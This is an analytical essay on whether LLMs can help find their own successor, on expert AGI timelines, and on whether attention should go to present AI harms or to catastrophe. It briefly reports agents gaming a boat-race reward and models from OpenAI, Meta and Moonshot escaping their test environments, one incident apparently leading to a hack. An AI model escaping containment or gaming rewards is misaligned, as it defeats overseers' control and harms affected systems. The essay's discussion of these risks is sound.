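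The result will hardly make anyone's software faster, but it matters here because experts had long looked for the missing idea. It shows that an LLM can contribute ideas to research, as well as labor. It doesn't show that an LLM can choose a worthwhile problem, because people had already stated this one exactly, and the randomized method gave them reason to hope that a solution existed.

The same is true of another result from that month. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most experts had already doubted that the speed-ups the conjecture rules out existed. Nobody has written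 down a comparable statement of what a successor to LLMs must do, let alone one that most experts believe.

LLMs can also prove experts wrong. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. That made him slightly less confident in the related, much more famous conjecture that P does not equal NP. An LLM that can overturn a standard assumption in computer science might also overturn one in machine learning.

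Machines have already discovered learning methods. In 2025 a DeepMind team that included David Silver, now of Ineffable Intelligence, published a reinforcement learning rule in *Nature* that a computer had found. A population of agents played many games, all learning by the same rule, while the system adjusted the rule so that the agents would learn to score higher. The final rule beat every human-designed one on a standard set of Atari games, and also did well on tests not used in the search. The system was not an LLM, and people had decided in advance what kind of rule it could look for. But a better learning rule is among the things that a successor to language models might need.

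DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, does use LLMs to propose changes to a program. Another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for such grids, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of LLMs it runs on, and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is an example of LLMs improving how LLMs are made, but a 1% saving is very far from a new paradigm.

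### Why proofs may be easier than paradigms

In all these successes, a computer could test each attempt easily and reliably, for example by checking a proof written in Lean or reading the score in a game. An LLM can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and still succeed, because the test identifies the good one. Aaronson says a Lean proof provides much more certainty than a mathematics journal would normally demand.

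A new paradigm has no such test. Suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 ideas for a successor, and exactly one is right. Researchers try each idea in a small model, and this test passes the right idea 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. About 50 wrong ideas will pass, so an idea that passes has only about a 2% chance of being right, whereas a proof checker would pass practically no wrong ideas.

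The researchers would then need to test the 50 or so survivors in larger models. At Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 figure of $200,000 for a training run that uses as much computation as a human lifetime, this would cost about $10 million, which a large company could easily afford. The more serious problem is that the right idea might fail the small test. Some methods show their advantage only at scale, and others need months of adjustment before they work at all. If the right idea had only a 10% chance of passing the small test, the researchers would probably discard it, and having the LLM propose ideas faster would not recover it.

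In a February 2026 interview, Steven Byrnes raised a related worry, comparing LLMs to airplanes and their successor to a rocket. A heat tile is progress toward a rocket, but it doesn't make airplanes any better. Similarly, people ignore research that could lead to a successor because it doesn't improve LLMs. An automated search that kept only the changes that improved an LLM's scores would discard such work for the same reason.

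This is a good argument against expecting something like AlphaEvolve to find a successor by chance while it tunes LLMs. It is weaker if researchers can define a small test for the ability that LLMs lack. For example, a small network that learned a hundred games one after another without forgetting any would attract attention, even if it couldn't write a sentence. The transformer also first showed its advantages at small scale. If critics describe the missing ability precisely enough to test, an automated search could use that test as its target.

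### Can LLMs leave their own paradigm?

Marblestone doubts that LLMs will soon invent a successor, arguing that it will be too hard for them to "go outside" the current paradigm. An LLM learns what AI research looks like from existing papers and code, and most of the recent ones are about LLMs. An obvious way to use an LLM is to ask it to improve the kind of model those papers describe. According to Transformer, others disagree and expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

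In 2025, Byrnes thought LLMs would probably help people find the new paradigm, but only in the way that Google and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) already did. In the February interview, he admitted that LLMs could now do more than he would have guessed earlier, if pressed. He accepted other people's reports about coding agents, though he hadn't yet installed one. But he still thought that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from their training data, and he didn't change his view of how they would help find the new paradigm.

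The comparison with ordinary tools has since become hard to defend. PyTorch saves researchers a lot of time, but no one has credited it with the main ideas of a paper. A defender of Byrnes could reply that theorems are a special case, for the reasons above, and that LLMs may still be only tools when nobody can check the answer.

He also conceded in the interview that if existing knowledge had brought mathematicians to the verge of a new concept, an LLM might come up with it. His example was schemes, which transformed algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. But he still thinks the model's fixed weights would keep it from building further concepts on top of the new one.

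If Byrnes is right about that, LLMs could find a successor that is one good idea away but not one that requires a long chain of new ideas. However, people could check each discovery, write it up and include it in the training data for the next LLM, which would then have the concept in its weights. A reader suggested a similar scheme to Byrnes, in which a million copies of one model would each gather a week of experience to train the next. He replied that the models would eventually make mistakes, train on them and get "dumber and dumber". Another reader objected that this need not happen if experiments and human reviewers filtered the training data first. That seems right to me for simple errors, but the filter would miss errors that the available tests can't detect.

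Newport objects that the companies avoid the technical details. He calls the idea that LLMs will program far better versions of themselves "a rhetorical crutch" for people who want to discuss science fiction in a serious tone. He is right that "the AI will work it out" is not a plan, and it would be foolish to treat it as a forecast. But some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can describe a discovery in detail before making it. The claim that LLMs can do particular parts of research is much less vague, and OpenAI's definition of a research intern is specific enough for an outsider to test.

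Whether LLMs could help find their successor depends largely on why they fall short of AGI. If they can't form new ideas, as Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs believes, the same weakness would also keep them from inventing AGI, and a critic can consistently expect little help from them. If they can't retain what they learn or understand the physical world, they could still be excellent research partners, because human colleagues could keep track of findings and handle anything physical. The proofs of 2026 make the second kind of limit look more likely than the first, at least for ideas that recombine existing methods. For example, Aaronson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about algebraic computation, on the same day. Both proofs seem to end with diagonalization, a technique he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

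### How this changes the argument

How long the wait for AGI is depends partly on how useful LLMs are when they reach their limits, though critics usually treat those limits as a reason to expect a long wait. The table below assumes, as before, that an advance like the transformer comes once every nine years on average, and shows the effect of speeding up the search. The speed-ups are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

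| Speed of the search | Median wait, one advance needed | Median wait, three in sequence | Chance of all three within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 years | 24 years | 10% |
| Doubled | 3 years | 12 years | 38% |
| Tripled | 2 years | 8 years | 65% |
| Five times as fast | 15 months | 5 years | 91% |

The critics' strongest argument for a long wait was that several advances are missing, and faster research weakens that argument most. If three advances are needed, a successor within ten years is unlikely at the current speed of research but more likely than not at triple that speed. These estimates cover only the time needed to find the ideas. Building the successor up to full size could add one to three years, and LLMs would shorten that stage less, because the speed of the chips limits how fast a training run can finish.

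The speed-up also has to apply to the search for alternatives to LLMs. If LLMs make it three times as fast to improve LLMs but contribute nothing to that search, the first row of the table still holds. That could happen, since the companies with the most LLM labor also have the most reason to use it on their existing products. But startups can rent many of the same models, and a company whose LLMs had stopped improving would have strong reason to assign its automated researchers to finding alternatives.

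The version of the critics' view that fits the evidence of 2026 is that LLMs will keep getting better at mathematics and programming without ever becoming AGI. If so, anyone looking for a successor will also have better and better tools, which shortens the reprieve. An early stall would make the reprieve longer, but the world would still have LLMs that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work.

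LLMs might also help people prepare for the successor. As OpenAI argues, an automated AI researcher can work on safety as well as capabilities. But it's usually easier to test whether a system can do something than whether it will behave well once it is powerful, so LLMs may speed up the invention of a successor more than the work of making it safe.

Marblestone's view suggests that the successor would need that work more than LLMs do. He told Transformer that LLMs pick up roughly normal human values from the text they imitate, but a system that learns entirely from its own experience doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks that by building LLMs first, people may have "dodged a bullet". If LLMs then invented a successor that learned the way those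 agents did, people would again face the danger of a system without human values.

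## How long a reprieve do dead-end arguments assume?

If LLMs never become AGI, the world gains a reprieve, or extra time before dangerous AI. Critics who call LLMs a dead end seldom say how long they expect it to last. They variously conclude that AGI won't arrive in the next few years, is decades away, or will never arrive. A delay of a few years is enough to answer someone who fears extinction by 2030, but it justifies ignoring the problem only if people can prepare in less time than that.

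### From "not soon" to "not ever"

Marcus (2025) draws the modest conclusion that "AGI is not imminent" and that LLMs are not the direct route to it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes his reasons from a draft he wrote in the summer of 2025. He wrote that LLMs misread clocks, made illegal chess moves, invented facts and coped badly with unfamiliar situations, and that nobody had a principled fix for any of these faults. He thought it "beggars belief" to expect fixes for all of them within 24 to 36 months.

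The dead-end argument is reasonable over two or three years, but it weakens with each added year. Marcus's own example of slow progress is the self-driving car. Waymo's cars were driving around Menlo Park a decade before he gave that example, and they still had not driven through a winter in Buffalo. This suggests a delay of ten or fifteen years rather than fifty.

Marcus's September 2026 reply to Jacob Coxon is less careful about dates. He tells readers not to worry about "that particular scenario", extinction by 2030. But in the subtitle he dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" without giving a date, although he expects superintelligence eventually. He has other reasons for doubting extinction, but the limits of today's AI support only the claim about 2030.

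Yann LeCun makes a bigger jump. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April lecture in which he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world and concluded that human-level AI was more than five years off. Six months later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, which most people would take to mean "never". Yet his company is trying to fix the helplessness he described.

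In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues against two publications from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his account, they hold that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete "within the next decade". His evidence is what nobody had observed between 2023 and 2025. Three years without a superintelligence are good evidence against a prediction of one for 2025 but weak evidence about 2035, especially if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

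### What the doubters say about dates

People who doubt LLMs often expect AGI sooner than their reputation suggests. In October 2024, LeCun wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and remarked that this hardly differed from Sam Altman's forecast. He was more cautious later at Brown, where he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path, without having arrived. He added that AI had always turned out harder than people thought.

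Demis Hassabis, who thinks one or two breakthroughs may be missing, said at Davos that AGI was "five to 10 years" away, according to Kahn. Ilya Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that a system that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, expects AGI to take about a decade. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his dates "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, but wrote that ten years should still count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". His forecast puts AGI at about 2035, which is within the near term, although news coverage treated it as a blow to the industry.

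A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum is far more confident of a delay. In October 2025 the writer put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, less than the chance that the Green Party's Jill Stein would win the presidency in 2028. The definition is demanding, since AGI must match people in reliability, in creativity and in how few examples it needs. Even so, the figure is hard to square with the writer's admission that AGI could take much more than 100 years or much less. If the median wait were 100 years and the chance were the same every year, the chance within seven years would be

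$$1 - 2^{-7/100} \approx 4.7\%$$

which is 47 times as high. To get from there to 0.1%, the writer relies on a second claim, that nobody could take a new paradigm from first idea to working AGI in seven years. Steven Byrnes replied that in 2018 the LLM was little more than a paper or two, and seven years later LLMs were passing nearly every written exam. The writer answered that LLMs still weren't AGI. That is true, but a figure below 0.1% requires near certainty that seven years is too short, and that nobody had already had the right idea. LeCun, for one, proposed his JEPA design in 2022.

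Software engineer Grady Booch went further still, saying in a conversation with Marcus that he thought AGI would not happen in our lifetimes. Marcus said he got depressed when he thought about how little deep progress the last 75 years had brought, but was cautiously optimistic about the next 75.

Forecasters who were not chosen for their doubts about LLMs give later dates than most of these doubters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The table compares their medians with the doubters' dates.

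| Who | When they said it | What they said | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, at Brown University | April 2026 | At best "on a good path" within five years | After 2031 |
| Marcus | 2025 | Not within two or three years | After 2028, no date given |
| Hassabis, in Kahn | January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Karpathy, in Fortune | October 2025 | About a decade | About 2035 |
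| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years | 2030 to 2050 |
| Effective Altruism Forum writer | October 2025 | Below 0.1% within seven years | After 2032, no date given |
| Booch | 2023 | Not in our lifetimes | Late this century or later |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
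| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 | |

Only Booch puts AGI far enough away that a government could leave it to another generation. Hassabis and Karpathy both think today's LLMs are not enough to reach AGI, but they still expect it by about 2036. Byrnes will not guarantee a delay of much more than a few years.

### What the 2050 forecast means

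A critic could fairly cite the survey's median of 2050 as expert support for a long reprieve, though the question was unusual. The institute asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

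The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would happen before 2100. Multiplying by that figure gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is only approximate because the medians come from different people's answers. AGI then becomes more likely than not around 2057, later than the headline date. But a 20% chance by 2039 is high for an event that might be catastrophic, and it comes from a panel with a reputation for caution.

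The survey's definition of AGI also gives a later date than a safety planner would choose. An AI that was superb at hacking and AI research but mediocre at family law would not count, and neither would one that a company kept for its own use. The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, on Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Many of them evidently expect enormous changes before AGI as the survey defines it.

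One of the experts' short-term forecasts looked slow even before the survey closed. It was for METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the predicted rise had happened in under three weeks. This is only weak evidence against the 2050 median, because a forecaster can misjudge progress in programming and still be right about a ceiling elsewhere.

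Some earlier forecasts did prove too slow. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Large surveys of AI researchers have been unstable too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, though that question also covers how fast businesses would adopt the machines. Dates that move so far in a year could move back, but assuming they will is a poor basis for planning.

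### How "long" became short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the debate over when advanced AI will arrive has shifted. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. One post from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance that it would come by 2036. People on the other side of the debate saw no sign that such AI would come in the next 30 years and concluded that society should deal with bias and surveillance instead. Some set the danger aside for later, and others dismissed it for good as science fiction.

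Toner thinks that debate was sensible because the two sides disagreed about a fact that mattered. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional skeptics had converged on a window of about 3 to 20 years. A skeptic who now says "not for 15 years" is giving a date that once counted as alarming, but often draws the conclusion that used to go with estimates of 30 years or more.

One reader replied that the shift had happened mainly in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The physicists may know better than programmers how hard their work is, but they may also know less about current AI, and they answered well before GPT-6.

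Caution used to favor the skeptics, since whoever predicts something unprecedented normally bears the burden of proof. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, shares the instinct to demand solid evidence such as clear trends, but no longer thinks it favors long timelines. His point applies more to LLMs than to a successor, which has no trend yet. Someone who accepts that LLMs are a dead end still has to estimate, without much evidence, when a successor will arrive.

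Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, recommends forecasting AI timelines with a wide range instead of a single year. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his own forecast for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, leaves a 10% chance that AI will take more than about 25 years to match top experts at nearly all mental work. Ord argues that forecasters who seem to disagree are often describing different parts of similar probability curves.

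### How long does preparation take?

Whether a ten-year reprieve is long enough depends on how long preparation takes. Toner's list of preparations includes better ways to measure, understand and align AI systems, independent bodies to verify companies' claims, technical expertise in government, and international agreement on safety. Nobody knows how long the whole list would take, but parts of it have precedents.

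In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI agents on human preferences, and five years later it was one of the methods behind ChatGPT. It made chatbots more helpful and less offensive but did not solve alignment. Marcus complains that none of the safety work that "doomers" have sponsored has led to "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". If a decade of work has not produced a solution, a decade's delay may not be enough. Marcus seems to agree, since he calls for far more safety work and thinks even a delay of 10 to 20 years would be short.

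People and institutions also need time. Ord remembers that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it.

Laws and treaties have often taken longer.

| Agreement | Starting point | Came into force | Years |
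|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 2021 | 2024, with duties phased in later | 3 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First scientific warning, 1974 | 1989 | 15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | UN working group, 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First atomic bombs, 1945 | 1970 | 25 |

The EU's law also depends on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

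All four agreements in the table are successes, so it makes diplomacy look more effective than it is. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it has still not come into force. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program, because the treaty had no system of inspection. Campaigners and supportive governments negotiated the ban on landmines in little more than a year, but the United States, China and Russia did not join. A treaty on AGI without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies likely to build it.

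Fear can speed up a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. They could act that quickly partly because chemists had been studying the problem for a decade and substitutes were within reach. Inspectors might easily check compliance with an AGI treaty if AGI needed huge data centers, but they might find it nearly impossible if Byrnes is right that a single gaming card would be enough.

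### What waiting costs

The survey's forecasts are fairly slow, but even they give a rough idea of how much a late start would raise the chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished. Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that AGI has arrived by year *y*. If work starts in year *s* and takes *d* years, the chance that AGI comes first is *F*(*s* + *d*). The table uses the experts' approximate chances from above, with linear interpolation between the dates.

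| Start | AGI comes before 13 years' work is done | AGI comes before 24 years' work is done |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 40% |
| 2036 | 38% | 53% |

Delaying a 13-year project by ten years nearly doubles the chance that it finishes too late. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in Sutskever's range of dates, it will more likely than not arrive before a 13-year project is finished, even if the project starts in 2026.

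The table treats work as going equally fast whenever it starts, which understates the case for waiting. Safety researchers in 2036 may know far more about what kind of AI they have to make safe. If that doubled their speed, starting late would still raise the 13-year project's chance of being overtaken from 20% to 26%, but it would lower the 24-year project's chance from 40% to 36%. Waiting can therefore make sense for work that is almost impossible to do without knowing the design, but it makes little sense for training people or negotiating inspections, which are useful for many kinds of AI.

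Ord also gives a reason for some delay. In 2035 different companies may lead the field, Washington will have a different government, and AI may work differently, so plans tied to the details of 2026 could be worthless by then. But he rejects waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, because that probably won't happen until the events are under way, when only crude responses are left.

### Mars, jets and asteroids

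Much of the public argument about waiting consists of analogies. The best known is from 2015, when Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed there yet, so he saw nothing useful to do about it.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This fits AI better, because several companies have made AGI their goal and are spending enormous sums on it. Overpopulation on Mars would also build up visibly, over generations. Ng's comparison was more reasonable in 2015, when hardly anyone had a credible plan for reaching AGI. A critic could say that without LLMs nobody has one now, but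 LeCun, Sutskever and David Silver all believe they have one and have raised the money to try it.

In a May 2024 post on X, LeCun compared urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to demanding safety rules in 1925 for airliners that would cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and that they did so later through decades of careful refinement.

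He is right that much safety engineering needs a design to work on. But aviation also learned a lot from disasters. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two broke apart in the air in 1954, killing everyone aboard. Investigators found metal fatigue, and their findings made later aircraft safer. Learning this way requires survivors who can still change the design, and people might not be able to change an AGI after losing control of it.

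Timing is the other difficulty. If safety engineers can't start until someone demonstrates a successor, they might have only one to three years while it is scaled up, on the estimate given earlier for a method that suits existing chips. Jet engineers had decades between the first engine and mass air travel. LeCun expects AI to develop just as gradually, and if it does, his analogy is a good one. If AI instead makes the sudden jump Byrnes expects, most of the time for preparation would come before the design was known.

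In another well-known reply, Russell uses the example of an asteroid. If astronomers saw one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, since nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. The analogy shows that distance in time alone is a poor reason for doing nothing, but it can't show that catastrophe is likely, because the asteroid has a known path and a certain impact and AGI does not. Russell is among the researchers in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* who remained worried after a year of talk about AI hype.

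Ord's volcano analogy accounts for the uncertainty better. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. But the analogy depends on the 20%. For someone who believes the chance is below 0.1%, the right response might be to monitor the volcano without relocating the town.

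### What "not ever" would need

Russell often tells a story that warns against saying "never". On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech in which he called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and scientists had a working reactor nine years later. But controlled fusion shows that a technology known to be possible can still take decades to build. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion powers the sun, and they still have no commercial fusion power plant.

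To conclude that AGI will never come, a critic would need an argument against all machine intelligence, but the dead-end claim only compares one kind of machine with what people can do. When LeCun says that LLMs lack a world model, or Marcus that they lack abstraction, each is describing something a better machine should have. Their arguments would make little sense if they thought no machine could have it.

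Some scholars argue that the reprieve is permanent, or close to it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough to run on a computer. If they are right, no successor to LLMs will match human intelligence either. But a machine might be able to do the work of a human mind without copying it, just as aircraft fly without flapping. LLMs produced the 2026 proofs even though they resemble a brain only loosely.

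In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical method can always use examples of human behavior to find a program that behaves like a person, because the time required grows too fast as situations get more complex. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that the proof allows human behavior to follow almost any pattern, while real behavior has a lot of structure that a learner can use. The result also concerns learning from human data, so it wouldn't rule out a system that learned from its own experience, which is what Silver's company intends to build.

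Any argument that AGI will never be built has to explain why evolution could produce general intelligence in a three-pound brain but engineers never will. A critic could answer that engineers could build AGI but will choose not to. That outcome would depend on politics, and would require every country capable of building AGI to keep an agreement not to do so for as long as the technology existed.

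## Should attention move from catastrophe to present harms?

Critics who call LLMs a dead end usually conclude that people should use the extra time to address the harms AI already causes. This conclusion needs separate support, because someone who is sure that AGI is 20 years away could still think those years are best spent preparing for it. The best arguments for focusing on present harms have little to do with the limits of LLMs.

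### The case for present harms

*Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists nonconsensual fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and the taking of artists' and writers' work among the harms of generative AI. Marcus thinks one could easily argue that the technology has been bad for society overall. He wrote this on October 24, during a wave of hacks that some called "Black October". *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that three days earlier, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Marcus also expects deaths, and *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his view that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks are enough.

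Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) has more alarming examples. It cites a CNN story that a US military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons program. Planes had already taken off to support a boarding party when officials looked into the analyst's report and called off the operation.

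In the second case, a US strike hit a school in Iran, killing about 120 children according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Jacobin cites Bloomberg's account that military staff had cut target selection from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Palantir's Maven system, which they assumed would catch any errors.

Harms like these already have victims, so nobody has to argue about whether they are possible. They often have an obvious remedy too, such as requiring someone to check an AI-written report against its sources before planes take off. No one can name a comparable remedy for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

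It is less certain how much of the harm AI caused. Press reports on the school also blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Jacobin also says 95% of students get AI to do their assignments, but the article it cites is about students using AI with assignments, which can involve much less than having AI do them.

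The Chinese ship is also an odd example to use in arguing for less attention to catastrophe, since the frightening part, as Jacobin itself points out, was the chance of war between two nuclear powers. It is better evidence that today's flawed AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

Newport expects cyber mayhem rather than catastrophe, and he blames the mayhem on the pursuit of superintelligence. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. He compares the OpenAI experiment that led to the Hugging Face hack to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He thinks companies could avoid such harms by making useful products and following ordinary safety rules for research.

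One of Newport's readers replied that companies have to test unsupervised agents because rivals and criminals will use them anyway, and that models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped their test environments. This weakens Newport's claim that the problem lies in the odd beliefs of two companies, but strengthens the case for rules that cover the whole industry. Another reader warned that swarms of agents could exploit flaws in banking and communications faster than people could fix them, in which case the harm could be much worse than "mayhem" suggests.

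### Does talk of doom help the AI companies?

Marcus thinks attention should move to present harms. He argues that a decade of doom talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He calls the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

Some of the history supports Marcus. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But investors have had a simpler reason to pay since 2022, when hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge in investment, and thought it more likely that ChatGPT caused both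 the investment and the worry. Even if Marcus is right about the side effects of the warnings, that doesn't show the warnings are false.

The German organization AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, takes a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the focus. They argue that treating AGI as inevitable turns the political question of what kinds of AI people want into a technical question of how to control AGI.

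They also distrust calculations that count the lives of all future generations. In these calculations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, but the 1% is a personal judgment, not a measured frequency. They add that someone who believes in human rights may not accept that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of those rights.

These are good objections to letting one calculation settle every priority, but the case for preparing doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance that everyone alive dies amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A program that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives on average, but nobody could observe whether it had worked, whereas a bank can count the frauds it stops. The best argument for focusing on present harms is therefore that people can tell what helps. This strongly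 supports spending a lot on those harms, but does little to justify spending nothing on a danger that is harder to measure.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Attention to present harms can grow without reducing attention to catastrophe if people can worry about both at once. Many critics assume they can't. In 2023, for example, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply to them.

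Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. The researchers showed participants five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

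Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group. A blank means the study did not report that measure.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
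| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051) and did not recur in the third study. The two impact results average a drop of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

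These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about deepfakes or bias. But they measure opinions right after reading, not the effect of months of coverage. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

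Grunewald (2023) looked for signs that worry about extinction had drawn attention away from present harms in the months after it surged that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. In Google search data, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear effect.

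The main evidence on the other side was Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak and warned that grants take months to reflect a change of mood.

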